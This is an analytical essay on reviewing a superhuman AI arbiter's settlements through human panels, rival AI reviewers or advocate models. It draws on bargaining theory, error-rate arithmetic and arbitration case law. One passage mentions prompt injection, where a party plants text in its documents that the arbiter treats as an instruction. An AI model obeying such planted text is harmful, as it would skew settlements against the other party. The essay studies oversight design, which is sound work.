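# Who should review a superhuman AI arbiter's settlement: human panels, rival AI reviewers or advocate models appointed by the parties

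## The arbiter, the settlement and the three kinds of reviewer

An AI arbiter is an AI system that settles a dispute between parties, such as two companies closing a joint venture or states that share a river. Each party submits its claims, its preferences and an account of what it would get without a deal. The arbiter returns a settlement, which divides benefits and duties among the parties. A party that dislikes the settlement can appeal, which means asking someone other than the arbiter to re-examine it. Whoever decides the appeal is the reviewer.

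In human institutions, the reviewer is usually about as expert as the person under review. But if the arbiter is superhuman, meaning that it computes settlements better than any human expert, the reviewer must be either a person who is worse at the task or another AI system, which may share the arbiter's faults.

No superhuman arbiter hears real disputes yet, so evidence about reviewing one must come from today's models, human courts and arbitration, or mathematics. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitration Explained* describes a current tool that drafts awards in two-party construction disputes without a hearing. A human arbitrator then revises the draft and issues the award. The National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) puts the limit at $25,000 per claim. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the tool had not produced an award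 as of March 2026.

### What the arbiter computes

An arbiter can aim at the deal that best meets some standard of fairness, or at the deal the parties would have reached on their own with enough time and information. Published proposals exist for both. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might handle advanced AI, proposes an arbiter of the first kind in *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*. This neutral adjudicator would read the contract, confirm its reading with the parties and collect evidence from each over private channels. Where the parties disagree, it would simulate a debate between reasonable points of view and then judge what is fairest overall.

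*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) takes the second route. It proposes that AI systems approximate the agreement that rational parties would form. One method is virtual bargaining, in which the system builds a model of each party and simulates a negotiation between the models. A full simulation takes a lot of computing time, so the system may use precedents or simple rules when the extra accuracy is not worth it. Even a very capable arbiter of this kind would sometimes use these approximations, and a party could reasonably complain that its case deserved the full simulation.

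One formula serves both aims, at least on paper. Call what a party would get without any settlement its disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution, which Levine and colleagues also use to measure their ideal, picks the settlement that makes this product as large as possible:

(A's share − A's disagreement point) × (B's share − B's disagreement point)

It is the only solution that satisfies four assumptions, as *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains. No other feasible deal can be better for one party without being worse for the other. Parties in identical positions get identical gains. The units used to measure each party's benefit make no difference. Removing options that nobody would have chosen leaves the answer unchanged.

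The formula also predicts the deal that rational players converge on when they take turns making offers. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) recounts this result and adds that human negotiators behave differently. They anchor on the first offer, shy away from losses and often accept an early deal when a better one is available. So an arbiter that predicted what two actual managers would have signed might give the advantage to whichever of them opened with the more aggressive number. Before the arbiter starts, the parties should agree on how rational it should assume they are when it works out "what they would have agreed".

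### Two firms and 100 units

Suppose firms A and B have 100 units of value to divide and can transfer it freely. Without a settlement, A would get 20 and B would get 30. If A's share is x, B's share is 100 − x, and the Nash product is (x − 20) × (70 − x). This is largest when x is halfway between 20 and 70, so A gets 45 and B gets 55. The settlement creates a surplus of 50 over what the firms would get without it, and each firm receives its disagreement point plus half the surplus.

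Now suppose the arbiter wrongly puts B's disagreement point at 40. The surplus then appears to be 40, and each firm gets half of it on top of its disagreement point. The settlement gives 40 to A and 60 to B, so A loses 5 units. In general, A's share is half of (100 + A's disagreement point − B's disagreement point), so A loses half a unit for every unit by which the arbiter overstates B's disagreement point.

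The wrong settlement still uses up all 100 units and leaves both firms better off than no deal. The arithmetic is correct once the false 40 is entered, so someone who checked only the calculation would find no error. A appeals the settlement.

### Why appeal against an arbiter that is usually right

Firm A's complaint concerns a wrong input, and wrong inputs will be common because the parties supply many of them. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), an early study of one machine under the shared control of several players, warns that players may gain by misreporting their beliefs and by exaggerating how much the machine's decisions affect them. In *Game Over* (2024), the legal scholar Horst Eidenmüller predicts that AI will make quick agreements in the middle of a visible bargaining range normal in commerce, and that sophisticated negotiators will respond by shifting the range.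 Firm B's inflated 40 shifts the range of possible shares for A from 20–70 to 20–60, which lowers the midpoint from 45 to 40.

A better arbiter could remove the incentive to lie only by giving up something else. Forethought acknowledges that impossibility theorems limit what is achievable, and the discussion under the LessWrong forum version, *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches*, names the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem as a central example. Roughly, when a buyer and seller each know privately what a trade is worth to them, no procedure that both would join voluntarily can secure honest reports and also complete every worthwhile trade, unless an outsider subsidises it. The theorem assumes fully rational parties, so the limits may be less strict in practice, but greater intelligence alone does not give the arbiter access to a fact that only B knows.

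A second ground for appeal is the standard of fairness. The main rival to Nash's formula, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, divides the gains in proportion to the largest gain each party could have made. For the two firms it gives the same 45 and 55, because each could have gained at most 50. Now suppose A has no use for more than 50 units. Nash's formula still gives 45 and 55, because that settlement is still available. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, A's largest possible gain drops to 30 while B's remains 50, and the settlement moves to 38.75 and 61.25. The choice of formula now changes A's share by 6.25 units, more than the false input did. Computing power can't show which formula is right, although a contract can specify one.

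*Servant of Many Masters* (2017) considers an agent that acts over a long period for several principals, such as individuals, companies or states, who hold different beliefs about the future. The paper proves that if the agent's policy leaves no mutual gain unused, it must give more weight over time to the principal whose predictions come true. This resembles settling a bet, and each side welcomes the arrangement at the start because each expects to win. The side that forecast badly will later get a smaller share and may well appeal against a settlement that contains no error.

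Bias is harder for a single party to spot because it shows up as a pattern across many cases. In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report), the lawyer Omer Er points out that past construction awards contain their writers' biases, and that a system which learns from those awards may entrench the biases and suppress legal arguments the awards never considered. A party might also tamper with the process by planting text in its documents that the arbiter treats as an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. Forethought says that high-stakes automated negotiation would need security that is not possible today.

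Finally, A might want an appeal even if the arbiter had made no mistake. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), people accept decisions when they can question them, get an impartial reconsideration within a known time and receive an explanation that makes sense to them. On this view, a review has value beyond the errors it catches, so even a reviewer who upholds every settlement can do some good, as long as the losing party believes the reviewer really looked. That is slightly uncomfortable, because the belief could be false.

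### Three designs for the appeal

The most familiar design is the human panel, a group of people who decide the appeal. In A's case, the panel would read the arbiter's reasons, ask B for the evidence behind the figure of 40 and decide whether to believe it. People can question witnesses, they answer to the law, and they did not go through the arbiter's training. But they are worse at the task than the arbiter, which is a serious problem if the settlement has thousands of terms that depend on each other, though it hardly matters when the dispute is about one number and one document. Some proposals also give people less authority than such a panel would have. In *RAILS* (2026), a scheme for clearing transactions between AI agents, a hard case can go to a human, but the human's finding counts as one more vote among those of the other verifiers.

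A rival AI reviewer is a second AI system, appointed by neither party, that checks the settlement or computes it afresh. It would take the same file, form its own estimate of B's disagreement point and, if that estimate came to 30, replace 40 and 60 with 45 and 55. Such a system could be as capable as the arbiter and could work through every term, but it might miss the arbiter's mistakes, since two systems with similar training may accept the same false document. Forethought's plan for appeals starts with a similar design, in which an automated system reconsiders the case in more depth for a small fee. The plan doesn't specify whether this must be a different system from the one that made the decision, which matters a great deal. Larger fees bring in human auditors, with the courts as a backstop.

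With advocate models, each party appoints an AI system to find and argue the errors that hurt that party. A's advocate would look for proof that B's alternative was worth only 30. B's advocate would defend the 40, or perhaps argue that A's own 20 was too generous. The judge who chooses between them must be a person, a panel or another AI, so this design always includes a reviewer of one of the other two kinds and inherits some of that reviewer's weaknesses. The advocates might help the judge focus. A judge who could never have found the false 40 among ten thousand pages may be able to tell who is right once one advocate has pointed to it and the other has replied. Forethought's sketch of automated negotiation also gives each party an AI delegate, with a neutral mediator between them, but those delegates negotiate a deal rather than dispute an existing one.

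### How to compare them

A reviewer can fail in two ways. It makes a missed error when it upholds a wrong settlement, as when A appeals against the 40 and the reviewer lets it stand. It makes a false reversal when it overturns a correct settlement. If the arbiter had set 45 and 55, and B had then persuaded the reviewer that B's disagreement point was really 40, A would have lost the same 5 units through the appeal.

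*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes wrong decisions that misjudge the truth from those that misjudge what the available information warrants. If B forged a letter offering it 40 units elsewhere, an arbiter that trusted the letter may have reasoned well and still produced a wrong settlement. If the letter offered 30 and the arbiter misread it, the settlement was also wrong given the information in the file. In either case, the reviewer misses an error by upholding the settlement. Both kinds of error presuppose an agreed standard of fairness. If the firms never chose between Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky, the reviewer has no correct settlement to restore.

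False reversals deserve more attention than they usually get, because a good arbiter makes few errors for a reviewer to correct. Suppose the arbiter was right in 950 of 1,000 appeals, and the reviewer misses one wrong settlement in five and overturns one correct settlement in ten. The reviewer would fix 40 of the 50 wrong settlements and miss 10, but it would also overturn 95 correct ones, so the number of wrong settlements would rise from 50 to 105. Real appeals would probably contain a higher share of errors, since parties with a genuine grievance have more reason to file. Even so, a careless reviewer can do more damage when the arbiter is more accurate.

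A review may also end with no answer. Under *RAILS*, if no escalation resolves a dispute, the obligation closes without a clearing. The two firms would then get 20 and 30, and together they would lose 50 units of surplus over a grievance worth 5.

Both error rates are therefore measures for comparing the designs, but they are hard to observe, because counting a superhuman arbiter's errors requires someone who can recognise them. This is a reason to measure the reviewer's independence from the arbiter separately, using error correlation, which is how much more often the two are wrong together than they would be if their errors were independent. One reader of the LessWrong version of Forethought's sketches worried that if every tool runs on the same class of models, a type of conflict that defeats one of them will tend to defeat them all. Tests on cases with known answers can estimate the correlation,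 and facts about who built each system and on what data give at least a hint of it.

Another measure is how acceptable the reviewer is to the losing party, which can conflict with accuracy. Firm A might trust three retired judges over a rival AI reviewer with half their error rate. The last measure is how much money and time the review takes. An appeal that costs Firm A more than 5 units is not worth filing even if the firm is certain to win. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that agreements between AI agents name arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods in advance, but notes that parties can then contest or unwind a deal only at human speed. Construction law partly remedies the delay by making the first ruling binding for the time being, so that work continues, and allowing a court or arbitrator to overturn it later. The Kluwer Mediation Blog's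 *AI Can Now Resolve Commercial Disputes* (2025) suggests the same approach for AI decisions. Firm A would then receive its 40 units while the reviewer decided whether it should have had 45.

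## What a reviewer can check, and when it should overturn

Firm A's appeal depends on one number, the 40 units that the arbiter accepted as B's disagreement point. Other appeals will challenge other parts of a settlement, and a reviewer who can check one part well may be unable to check another. A settlement has six parts that can each go wrong separately: the procedure, the factual inputs, the parties' preferences, the computation, any forecast of what the parties would have agreed to, and the standard of fairness.

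### The layers of a settlement

A reviewer checks the procedure by comparing the records with the rules. The records should show whether A had a chance to answer B's evidence, whether the model that ran was the one named in the contract, and whether anyone planted instructions in a document. This check depends more on good logs than on the reviewer's intelligence. Existing automated decisions often fail on procedure. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites reports of US states that used algorithms without notifying people of the decision, explaining it adequately or telling them how to appeal. It adds that European data protection law gives people a right to contest some fully automated decisions but leaves open how the review should work.

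A reviewer can check factual inputs by ordinary investigation. It can read the letter in which another company offered B 40 units and call that company to confirm the offer. A person may do this as well as any arbiter. But B's disagreement point also depends on what B would have done with the offer, which no document can establish.

Preferences are harder to check, because the only evidence is what a party says and does. Suppose A told the arbiter that early payment mattered more to it than a large share, and on appeal says the reverse. The reviewer can look at A's past contracts, or give A a series of choices and look for contradictions. But A has now seen the settlement and knows which answers would help its appeal. It seems safer to hold A to its first statement unless the arbiter recorded that statement wrongly.

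The computation produces the settlement from the inputs and preferences. The arbiter's advantage over a human reviewer is greatest at this step, yet checking it can take little work, as the next part explains.

A forecast matters only if the arbiter's task was to predict the deal the parties would have reached. Nobody can check that prediction directly, because the negotiation never took place. The reviewer can test the arbiter's method on past negotiations with known results, but the average error rate from such a test is weak evidence of whether the arbiter was right about A and B.

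The reviewer can check whether the arbiter used the standard of fairness named in the contract. If the contract names none, the reviewer has nothing to check the arbiter's choice against.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some work, but anyone given 89 and 97 can multiply them and see that they are right. The factors are a certificate, meaning extra material that comes with an answer and makes it easy to check.

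The Nash solution has a certificate whenever the set of possible deals is convex, which means that any mixture of two possible deals is also possible. Write a and b for what a deal gives A and B above their disagreement points, and a\* and b\* for these gains under the arbiter's settlement. The certificate is a straight line that passes through the settlement and has every possible deal on it or below it:

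a/a\* + b/b\* = 2

For any deal on or below this line, the two ratios average at most 1. Two positive numbers that average at most 1 have a product of at most 1, so a × b can't exceed a\* × b\*. No possible deal has a larger Nash product than the settlement, and the reviewer has shown this without searching the alternatives. Convexity guarantees that such a line exists if the settlement is correct.

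In the two-firm example, the correct settlement of 45 and 55 gives each firm a gain of 25. The line is a/25 + b/25 = 2, which simplifies to a + b = 50. The surplus is only 50, so every possible deal lies on or below the line, which completes the check.

When the deal has more limits, it is less obvious that no possible deal lies above the line, so the arbiter has to prove that too. If the limits and benefits are linear, the proof consists of one weight for each limit. For example, if A had no use for more than 40 units, the correct settlement would be 40 and 60, with gains of 20 and 30. The line would be a/20 + b/30 = 2, or 3a + 2b = 120. The arbiter would supply the weights 2 and 1, because twice the limit a + b ≤ 50 plus once the limit a ≤ 20 gives 3a + 2b ≤ 120. For a settlement with ten thousand limits, a short, well-tested program that shares no training with the arbiter could do this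 arithmetic.

Many real terms are all-or-nothing, such as which firm keeps a patent, so the set of deals may not be convex. In that case, a correct settlement may have no line of this kind. A line drawn above all the deals would still give an upper bound on how much better any other deal could be.

The false settlement also passes the test. If B's disagreement point is 40, the settlement of 40 and 60 gives each firm a gain of 20, the line is a + b = 40, and every possible deal lies on or below it. Yet A still receives 5 units too little. If the reviewer corrects B's disagreement point to 30, the check fails. The gains become 20 and 30, and the deal of 45 and 55 scores 25/20 + 25/30, or about 2.08, which is above the limit of 2. But nothing in the certificate would prompt the reviewer to make that correction.

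A certificate can prove that a forecast follows from the arbiter's model of the two firms, but not that the model describes the firms accurately. It also can't establish which fairness standard to use, since an arbiter could correctly certify one settlement under Nash's formula and a different one under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

### When the reviewer disagrees with the arbiter

Where there is no certificate, the reviewer may have to form its own opinion, for example on whether B could have got 40 units elsewhere. Suppose the arbiter answers such yes-or-no questions correctly 98% of the time and the reviewer 80%, with independent errors. The arbiter is wrong and the reviewer right with probability 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016. The arbiter is right and the reviewer wrong with probability 0.98 × 0.20 = 0.196. So they disagree with probability 0.212, and when they do, the arbiter is wrong with probability 0.016/0.212,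 or about 7.5%.

A reviewer who overturned the arbiter at every disagreement would make more than twelve false reversals for each error it corrected. Accuracy would fall from 98% to 80%, because the final answer would always be the reviewer's.

To do better, the reviewer needs evidence that turns up far more often when the arbiter is wrong than when it is right. A specific fault that others can check is evidence of this kind, for example that the arbiter recorded 40 and the letter says 30. Suppose the reviewer can point to such a fault in half of the wrong answers, and mistakenly thinks it has found one in 1 of every 200 correct answers. These two rates are invented, but they allow a comparison over 1,000 questions:

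| When the reviewer overturns | Errors corrected | Missed errors | False reversals | Wrong answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| At any disagreement | 16 | 4 | 196 | 200 |
| Only for a specific fault | 10 | 10 | about 5 | about 15 |

The 7.5% depends on the assumptions. If the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the arbiter, a disagreement is even weaker evidence that the arbiter erred. But the questions that parties appeal will be harder than average. If the arbiter were right on only 80% of those, and the reviewer did equally well, each would be equally likely to be right when they disagreed. On a yes-or-no question, the reviewer should prefer its own answer only if it is the more accurate of the two on that kind of question. It can be more accurate than even a superhuman arbiter if it has information the arbiter lacked, for example from telephoning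 the company that wrote to B. So deference could reasonably vary by layer, with little for facts that the reviewer can investigate itself and much more for forecasts.

A reviewer who nearly always gives way is still useful if it looks for specific faults, which in the table removes a quarter of the wrong answers. Under this rule, Firm A would win its appeal if the figure in the letter was 30, and lose if it merely thought the arbiter had been too optimistic about B's prospects. Such a reviewer is less useful against errors that nobody can state briefly. A settlement with ten thousand linked terms might be slightly unfair to A throughout, even if the arbiter misread no letter, and a weak reviewer would then uphold it. Less deference wouldn't help much, since the reviewer can't see the error in either case. Someone would have to find the error and explain it, which is the purpose of advocate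 models.

### What existing law lets a reviewer overturn

Lawyers have long distinguished two standards of review. In fresh (*de novo*) review, the reviewer decides the matter again without deferring to the first decision. In deferential review, the reviewer overturns that decision only for a defined and serious fault.

Courts generally review arbitration awards deferentially. In the United States, Section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act, *Same; vacation; grounds; rehearing* (2024), lets a court set aside an award if someone procured it by corruption, fraud or undue means, or if an arbitrator was evidently partial or corrupt. A court may also set aside an award if the arbitrators misbehaved, for instance by refusing to hear material evidence, exceeded their powers or failed to produce a definite award. A wrong answer is not a ground for setting aside an award, though Section 11 lets a court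 correct an "evident material miscalculation". The Act therefore allows review of the procedure, fraud in the inputs and obvious errors in computation.

The Supreme Court refused to let parties add to this list in *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008, text on FindLaw). Hall Street, a landlord, wanted its tenant Mattel to pay for cleaning up a polluted site. Their arbitration agreement required the trial court to overturn any award that rested on an error of law. The arbitrator ruled for Mattel, reasoning that the lease covered environmental laws and that Oregon's drinking water act was instead a human health law. The trial court held that this was legally wrong and sent the case back to the arbitrator, who then ruled for Hall Street.

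The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that parties who use the Act's fast-track procedure can't widen the review by contract. The majority reasoned that the listed faults are all extreme, and that full appeals on law and evidence would make arbitration a mere prelude to litigation. Justice Stevens, in dissent, called the arbitrator's error "rather glaring" and saw no reason to forbid a review that both sides had fairly negotiated. The majority said it did not know whether parties would abandon arbitration without wider review, as Hall Street's side predicted, or whether allowing it would drive them from the courts, as one of Mattel's supporters predicted.

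Parties can still get wider review in California, where courts will review an award for legal error if the agreement plainly provides for it, according to Richard Aronson and Michael Zuckerman, two arbitrators writing in the legal magazine Advocate. Parties can also build an appeal into the arbitration. Under the American Arbitration Association's *Optional Appellate Arbitration Rules* (2013), a new panel, normally of three arbitrators, can overturn an award for a material and prejudicial error of law or for clearly erroneous findings of fact. The panel works from the existing record and takes no new evidence. Firm A could use such an appeal if the arbiter had misread B's letter. If A learned only afterwards that B had forged the letter, it would have to go to court and rely on the fraud ground.

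National courts cannot review the awards of the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body that administers claims by foreign investors against states. Under Article 52 of its convention, a committee may annul an award for any of five reasons: an improperly constituted tribunal, a manifest excess of powers, corruption, a serious departure from a fundamental rule of procedure, or a failure to state reasons. ICSID's *Updated Background Paper on Annulment* (2024) reports that the drafters voted 17 to 8 against adding "manifestly incorrect application of the law" as a ground. Their chairman, Aron Broches, described mistakes of law and fact as an inherent risk of decisions that cannot be appealed.

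ICSID committees rarely annul awards. Linklaters' *ICSID Caseload Statistics 2026* (2026) reports that by the end of 2025 they had annulled 26 of 523 awards in whole or in part and rejected 119 applications. The law firm treats these figures as evidence of finality. The figures don't measure how many awards were wrong, because a committee must let an award stand if it finds only an ordinary mistake.

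These rules require deference because the parties chose a quick and final decision, and none of them assumes that the arbitrator is more capable than the reviewer. The calculation with 98% and 80% gives a different reason to defer, but it holds only while the arbiter is that accurate, so somebody would have to keep testing the arbiter's accuracy.

The legal grounds also fit an AI arbiter badly. In *The Silicon Arbiter*, the lawyer David L. Evans (2026) argues that words such as "partiality" and "corruption" presuppose a human arbitrator, so US courts can't confirm an award that an AI system made alone. Evans acknowledges that other scholars read the Act as letting parties choose an AI arbitrator. If Congress wants to allow such awards, Evans suggests adding algorithmic malfunction, systematic bias and processing failures as grounds for review, and letting courts examine the system as well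 as the award. If Evans is right about the present Act, an AI settlement would bind the parties only as a contract. The limits in *Hall Street* would then presumably not apply, and A and B could write their own standard of review.

### What should happen after a reversal

A reviewer who finds a fault still has to choose a remedy. The American Arbitration Association's appeal panel either adopts the original award or substitutes its own, and it may not send the case back. This would work well if a settlement between two firms rested on one false number, since the reviewer could change a 40–60 split to 45–55. If the settlement had ten thousand linked terms, a human panel that wrote its own would be taking over a task that the arbiter does better.

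Other systems allow the case to go back to the original arbitrator. Under the U.S. Code, a court that sets aside an award may direct the arbitrators to rehear the case if the time limit in the arbitration agreement has not run out. Advocate notes that the private provider Judicate West also lets some remedies go through the original arbitrator. A human arbitrator may need months to rehear a case and may stick to the first answer. An AI arbiter could run the case again with B's disagreement point set to 30 and everything else unchanged, and supply a new certificate. The reviewer would have decided only the point it was competent to decide. But if the fault lies in the arbiter, such as a bias from its training, the second settlement may well repeat it.

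Annulment makes more sense when the arbiter is faulty. An ICSID annulment cancels the award without replacing it, and either party may then take the dispute to a new tribunal, which need not follow the annulment committee's reasoning. This would be a clumsy remedy for firm A's grievance, because A would give up a settlement worth 40, fall back to 20, and hope to get 45 later.

Committees can also annul part of an award, and did so in 17 of the 26 cases Linklaters counts. Partial annulment is risky when the terms of a settlement depend on each other. If B accepted a lower price in exchange for a penalty clause, striking out only the clause would leave B with the lower price and no protection.

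Sending the parties back to negotiate makes sense when they never chose a standard of fairness, because they can still choose one themselves. Agreeing will be harder than at the start, because each firm now knows which formula pays it more. The reviewer could set a deadline after which a default standard applies, but this gives whoever picks the default a good deal of power.

### Who reviews the reviewer

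Reviewers make mistakes too, and the party that loses an appeal may want another. At ICSID, parties had resubmitted 11 disputes after an annulment by the end of 2023, and 5 of these led to awards that a party then tried to annul again. According to ICSID, only one of these second attempts had any success, and it was against a supplementary decision.

Each extra round of review reduces errors by less than the one before. Take again the reviewer who corrects half of the wrong answers and reverses 1 in 200 of the correct ones. The first review cuts the wrong answers per 1,000 from 20 to about 15. A second, similar review would cut them to about 12.4, and a third to about 11.1. More rounds could not bring the number below about 10, because at that point each round would add as many errors as it removed. The real gains would probably be smaller, because an error that one reviewer missed is probably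 harder for the next to find. If reviewers could overturn an answer whenever they disagreed with it, the final answer would be only as good as the last reviewer, however many came before.

Delay is the other argument for stopping. Aronson and Zuckerman warn in Advocate that a disappointed party may appeal to postpone enforcement or gain leverage, and the majority in *Hall Street* regarded prompt resolution as arbitration's essential virtue. AI adds a further problem because better models keep appearing. Firm B could wait a few months and ask for a review by a system that outperforms the arbiter. By the logic of the calculation above, that system's disagreement would be good evidence of an error. But by then the firms may have hired staff and signed leases based on the settlement. If every new model could reopen it, they could never safely rely on it, so finality requires letting some settlements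 stand even after a better system has shown them to be wrong.

A deadline for appeals can have an exception for fraud. ICSID allows a tribunal to revise its award when a newly discovered fact would decisively affect it. Under a similar rule, A could reopen the settlement after the deadline if it discovered that B had forged the letter. Without such a rule, B would keep the extra 5 units if nobody noticed the forgery before the deadline.

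## Human panels: whether people can follow the arbiter's reasoning

The usual objection to human panels is that their members would be reviewing work that none of them could have done. Set out in full, the objection has three premises:

- Review is useful only if it detects errors.
- Detecting an error requires following the reasoning that produced the settlement.
- People cannot follow the reasoning of a superhuman arbiter.

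If all of this is true, the panel can either rubber-stamp every settlement or overturn some for reasons unrelated to whether they are wrong. If the arbiter is usually right, overturning settlements at random would undo far more correct ones than wrong ones.

An institution could test whether a panel can follow the arbiter's reasoning by giving it a mix of correct settlements and settlements with planted errors. A panel that rubber-stamps would overturn almost no settlements, and a panel that guesses would overturn both kinds at the same rate. The planted errors should resemble the ones a superhuman arbiter makes, but perhaps nobody knows what those look like.

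The argument is about panels that work alone, since human judges who hear AI debaters have someone to point out errors to them. Even when a panel works alone, the prospect of review can prevent errors, so it is not quite true that review must detect errors to be useful. Firm B gained 5 units by inflating its disagreement point from 30 to 40. Suppose a panel would expose such a lie one time in five, and the contract would then cancel the gain and fine B 20 units. B's expected gain from lying is 0.8 × 5 = 4 units and its expected fine is 0.2 × 20 = 4 units, so on average B gains nothing by lying. The panel still has to catch some lies, so the objection depends mainly on the other two premises.

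### Finding an error without following the reasoning

A panel can often find an error without understanding how the arbiter reached its answer. It can call the company that wrote to B, compare the logs with the agreed procedure, or run a short program that checks a certificate. A Canadian court recently overturned an arbitration award after a similarly simple check.

The case is the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). A care centre called Osman wanted about $1.2 million from a public health body for 23 months when it had beds available but was not paid. The contract gave Osman 90 days to file a written notice of disagreement. The notice came almost three years after the health body refused to pay, so the arbitrator dismissed the claim as late.

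Quebec law did not allow the court to review whether the arbitrator was right. Even a surprising or legally weak award must stand, and Judge Martin Sheehan rejected the argument that this one violated public policy. But the award relied on an article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award. Nobody could find the article, and neither the court decisions nor the earlier award existed as cited. The reference numbers of the court decisions led to unrelated cases. Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had handed the decision over to an AI tool. He set the award aside and ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes this as the first publicly reported annulment of an award over AI-generated reasoning.

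The court found a decisive fault by looking up five references, but it did not show that the result was wrong. The judge cited a real decision in which Quebec's Court of Appeal had enforced a similar notice clause, so a new arbitrator might well dismiss the claim again. The judge also said that AI drafting or a false reference does not necessarily invalidate an award. In this case, though, the invented authorities were the only legal support for the arbitrator's reasoning, and a proper look at the law might have changed the arbitrator's mind.

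False citations are good evidence that something went wrong, but weaker evidence of what. A comment posted in the arbitrator's name below Droit-inc's report of the case, *Hallucinations juridiques* (2026), gives a different account: the arbitrator wrote the whole award alone, then added references from outside help without formally checking them. If so, the fault was carelessness rather than delegation. The court did not have this account when it ruled.

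This kind of check will also catch less as AI improves. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI if there were no hallucinations to reveal it. A superhuman arbiter would presumably cite real cases correctly. The panel could still investigate a forged letter from B, since that fault lies outside the arbiter, but an error of judgment in a well-written settlement would leave no such evidence. To find the error, the panel would need at least some understanding of the reasoning.

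### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess offers a direct test of whether people can learn from a superhuman system. The program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach new ideas from AlphaZero to four of the world's best players, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

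The researchers searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of activity associated with particular plans. They kept the patterns that contained information absent from human games, then dropped any that a second AI system couldn't learn from examples. For each remaining pattern, they picked chess positions in which AlphaZero's move depended on it.

Each grandmaster worked through three or four concepts in three stages, with four positions per concept at each stage. They first chose moves without help, then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred move and some of the lines it had calculated, and finally chose moves in new positions that used the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

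| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages correspond to 13 correct answers out of 52 before the teaching and 24 after it. The fourth player solved one more position after the teaching than before. The study had no comparison group of players who practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines, and the later positions may have been easier, so the teaching may not explain the whole improvement.

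The players' comments are better evidence that they understood something. In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a black pawn could chase it away. The grandmaster had moved the bishop directly to the square it would later retreat to. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster could explain that the detour provoked the pawn into advancing, and that the advanced pawn became a weakness. This player had found none of the four moves for that concept at first, and found two afterwards.

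The teaching failed for another concept, which involved giving up material for space. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one position before the teaching, but rejected its move in a later position because of a reply that seemed to protect Black's extra material. In AlphaZero's analysis, that reply left a black rook badly placed. Schut and colleagues also noticed that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a more familiar one.

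So people can probably follow some superhuman reasoning, but an appeal panel would be in a worse position than these players. The researchers taught the players only concepts that a second AI could learn, whereas a panel would have to review the whole settlement, including the parts that are hard to teach. The players were also among the best in the world at the task, and few arbitrators are that good at forecasting how a joint venture would have fared.

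The scoring also makes the result harder to apply to appeals. Players scored by agreeing with AlphaZero, which makes sense in chess because AlphaZero plays better than people, but a panel has to recognise when the arbiter is wrong. If the arbiter systematically overrated large firms' alternatives, a panel trained on its past settlements would overrate them too. Such training could therefore help a panel understand the arbiter but make the panel less independent.

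### Why a proof is easier to follow than a settlement

People can also come to understand a result that an AI system reached without them. In 2008, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that quantum computers can solve a problem exponentially faster than ordinary computers only if the problem has some special structure, with speed measured by how many times the computer reads its input. They reduced this to the claim that if the value of a low-degree polynomial varies enough, at least one input variable must have a substantial influence on it.

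On 6 November 2026, the company Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of a conjecture about quantum computers. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* reports that the company's research system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, found a complete proof on the third day of the run and later improved it twice. The main step is a new inequality that comes from pairing binary inputs. The proof builds on earlier work by human mathematicians, which gave experts a familiar place to start.

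UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that Aaronson considered the proof correct without fully understanding it. Lean, a program that checks each logical step of a proof, had accepted it, and the company had shown it to leading researchers, who had explained it. A panel could divide its work in the same way. One member with the right training might follow a difficult argument, a program might check the calculations, and the others could reasonably rely on both.

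People can check a proof step by step because each step either follows from earlier ones or doesn't, so finding one bad step is enough to show a fault. A forecast can be wrong even when no single step looks wrong. Suppose the arbiter estimated B's disagreement point, what B would earn without a deal, from 200 small signs of its commercial strength, such as staff turnover and the tone of its lenders' letters. If the arbiter rated each sign 0.05 units too high, the errors would add up to 10 units and raise the estimate from the correct 30 to 40. The panel could read and understand all 200 entries and find nothing worth disputing. Later events wouldn't reveal the error either, because B took the deal and nobody will see what it would have earned without it.

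A panel can understand how the arbiter weighed the parties' interests and still be unable to prove the result right or wrong. When two states share a river, for example, the arbiter may have to decide how much irrigation for one is worth a given loss of fish for the other. Unless the states agreed on a standard beforehand, a panel that disagreed would be making a competing value judgment. There may be good reasons to let people make that judgment, but they can't rest on people understanding the dispute better than the arbiter.

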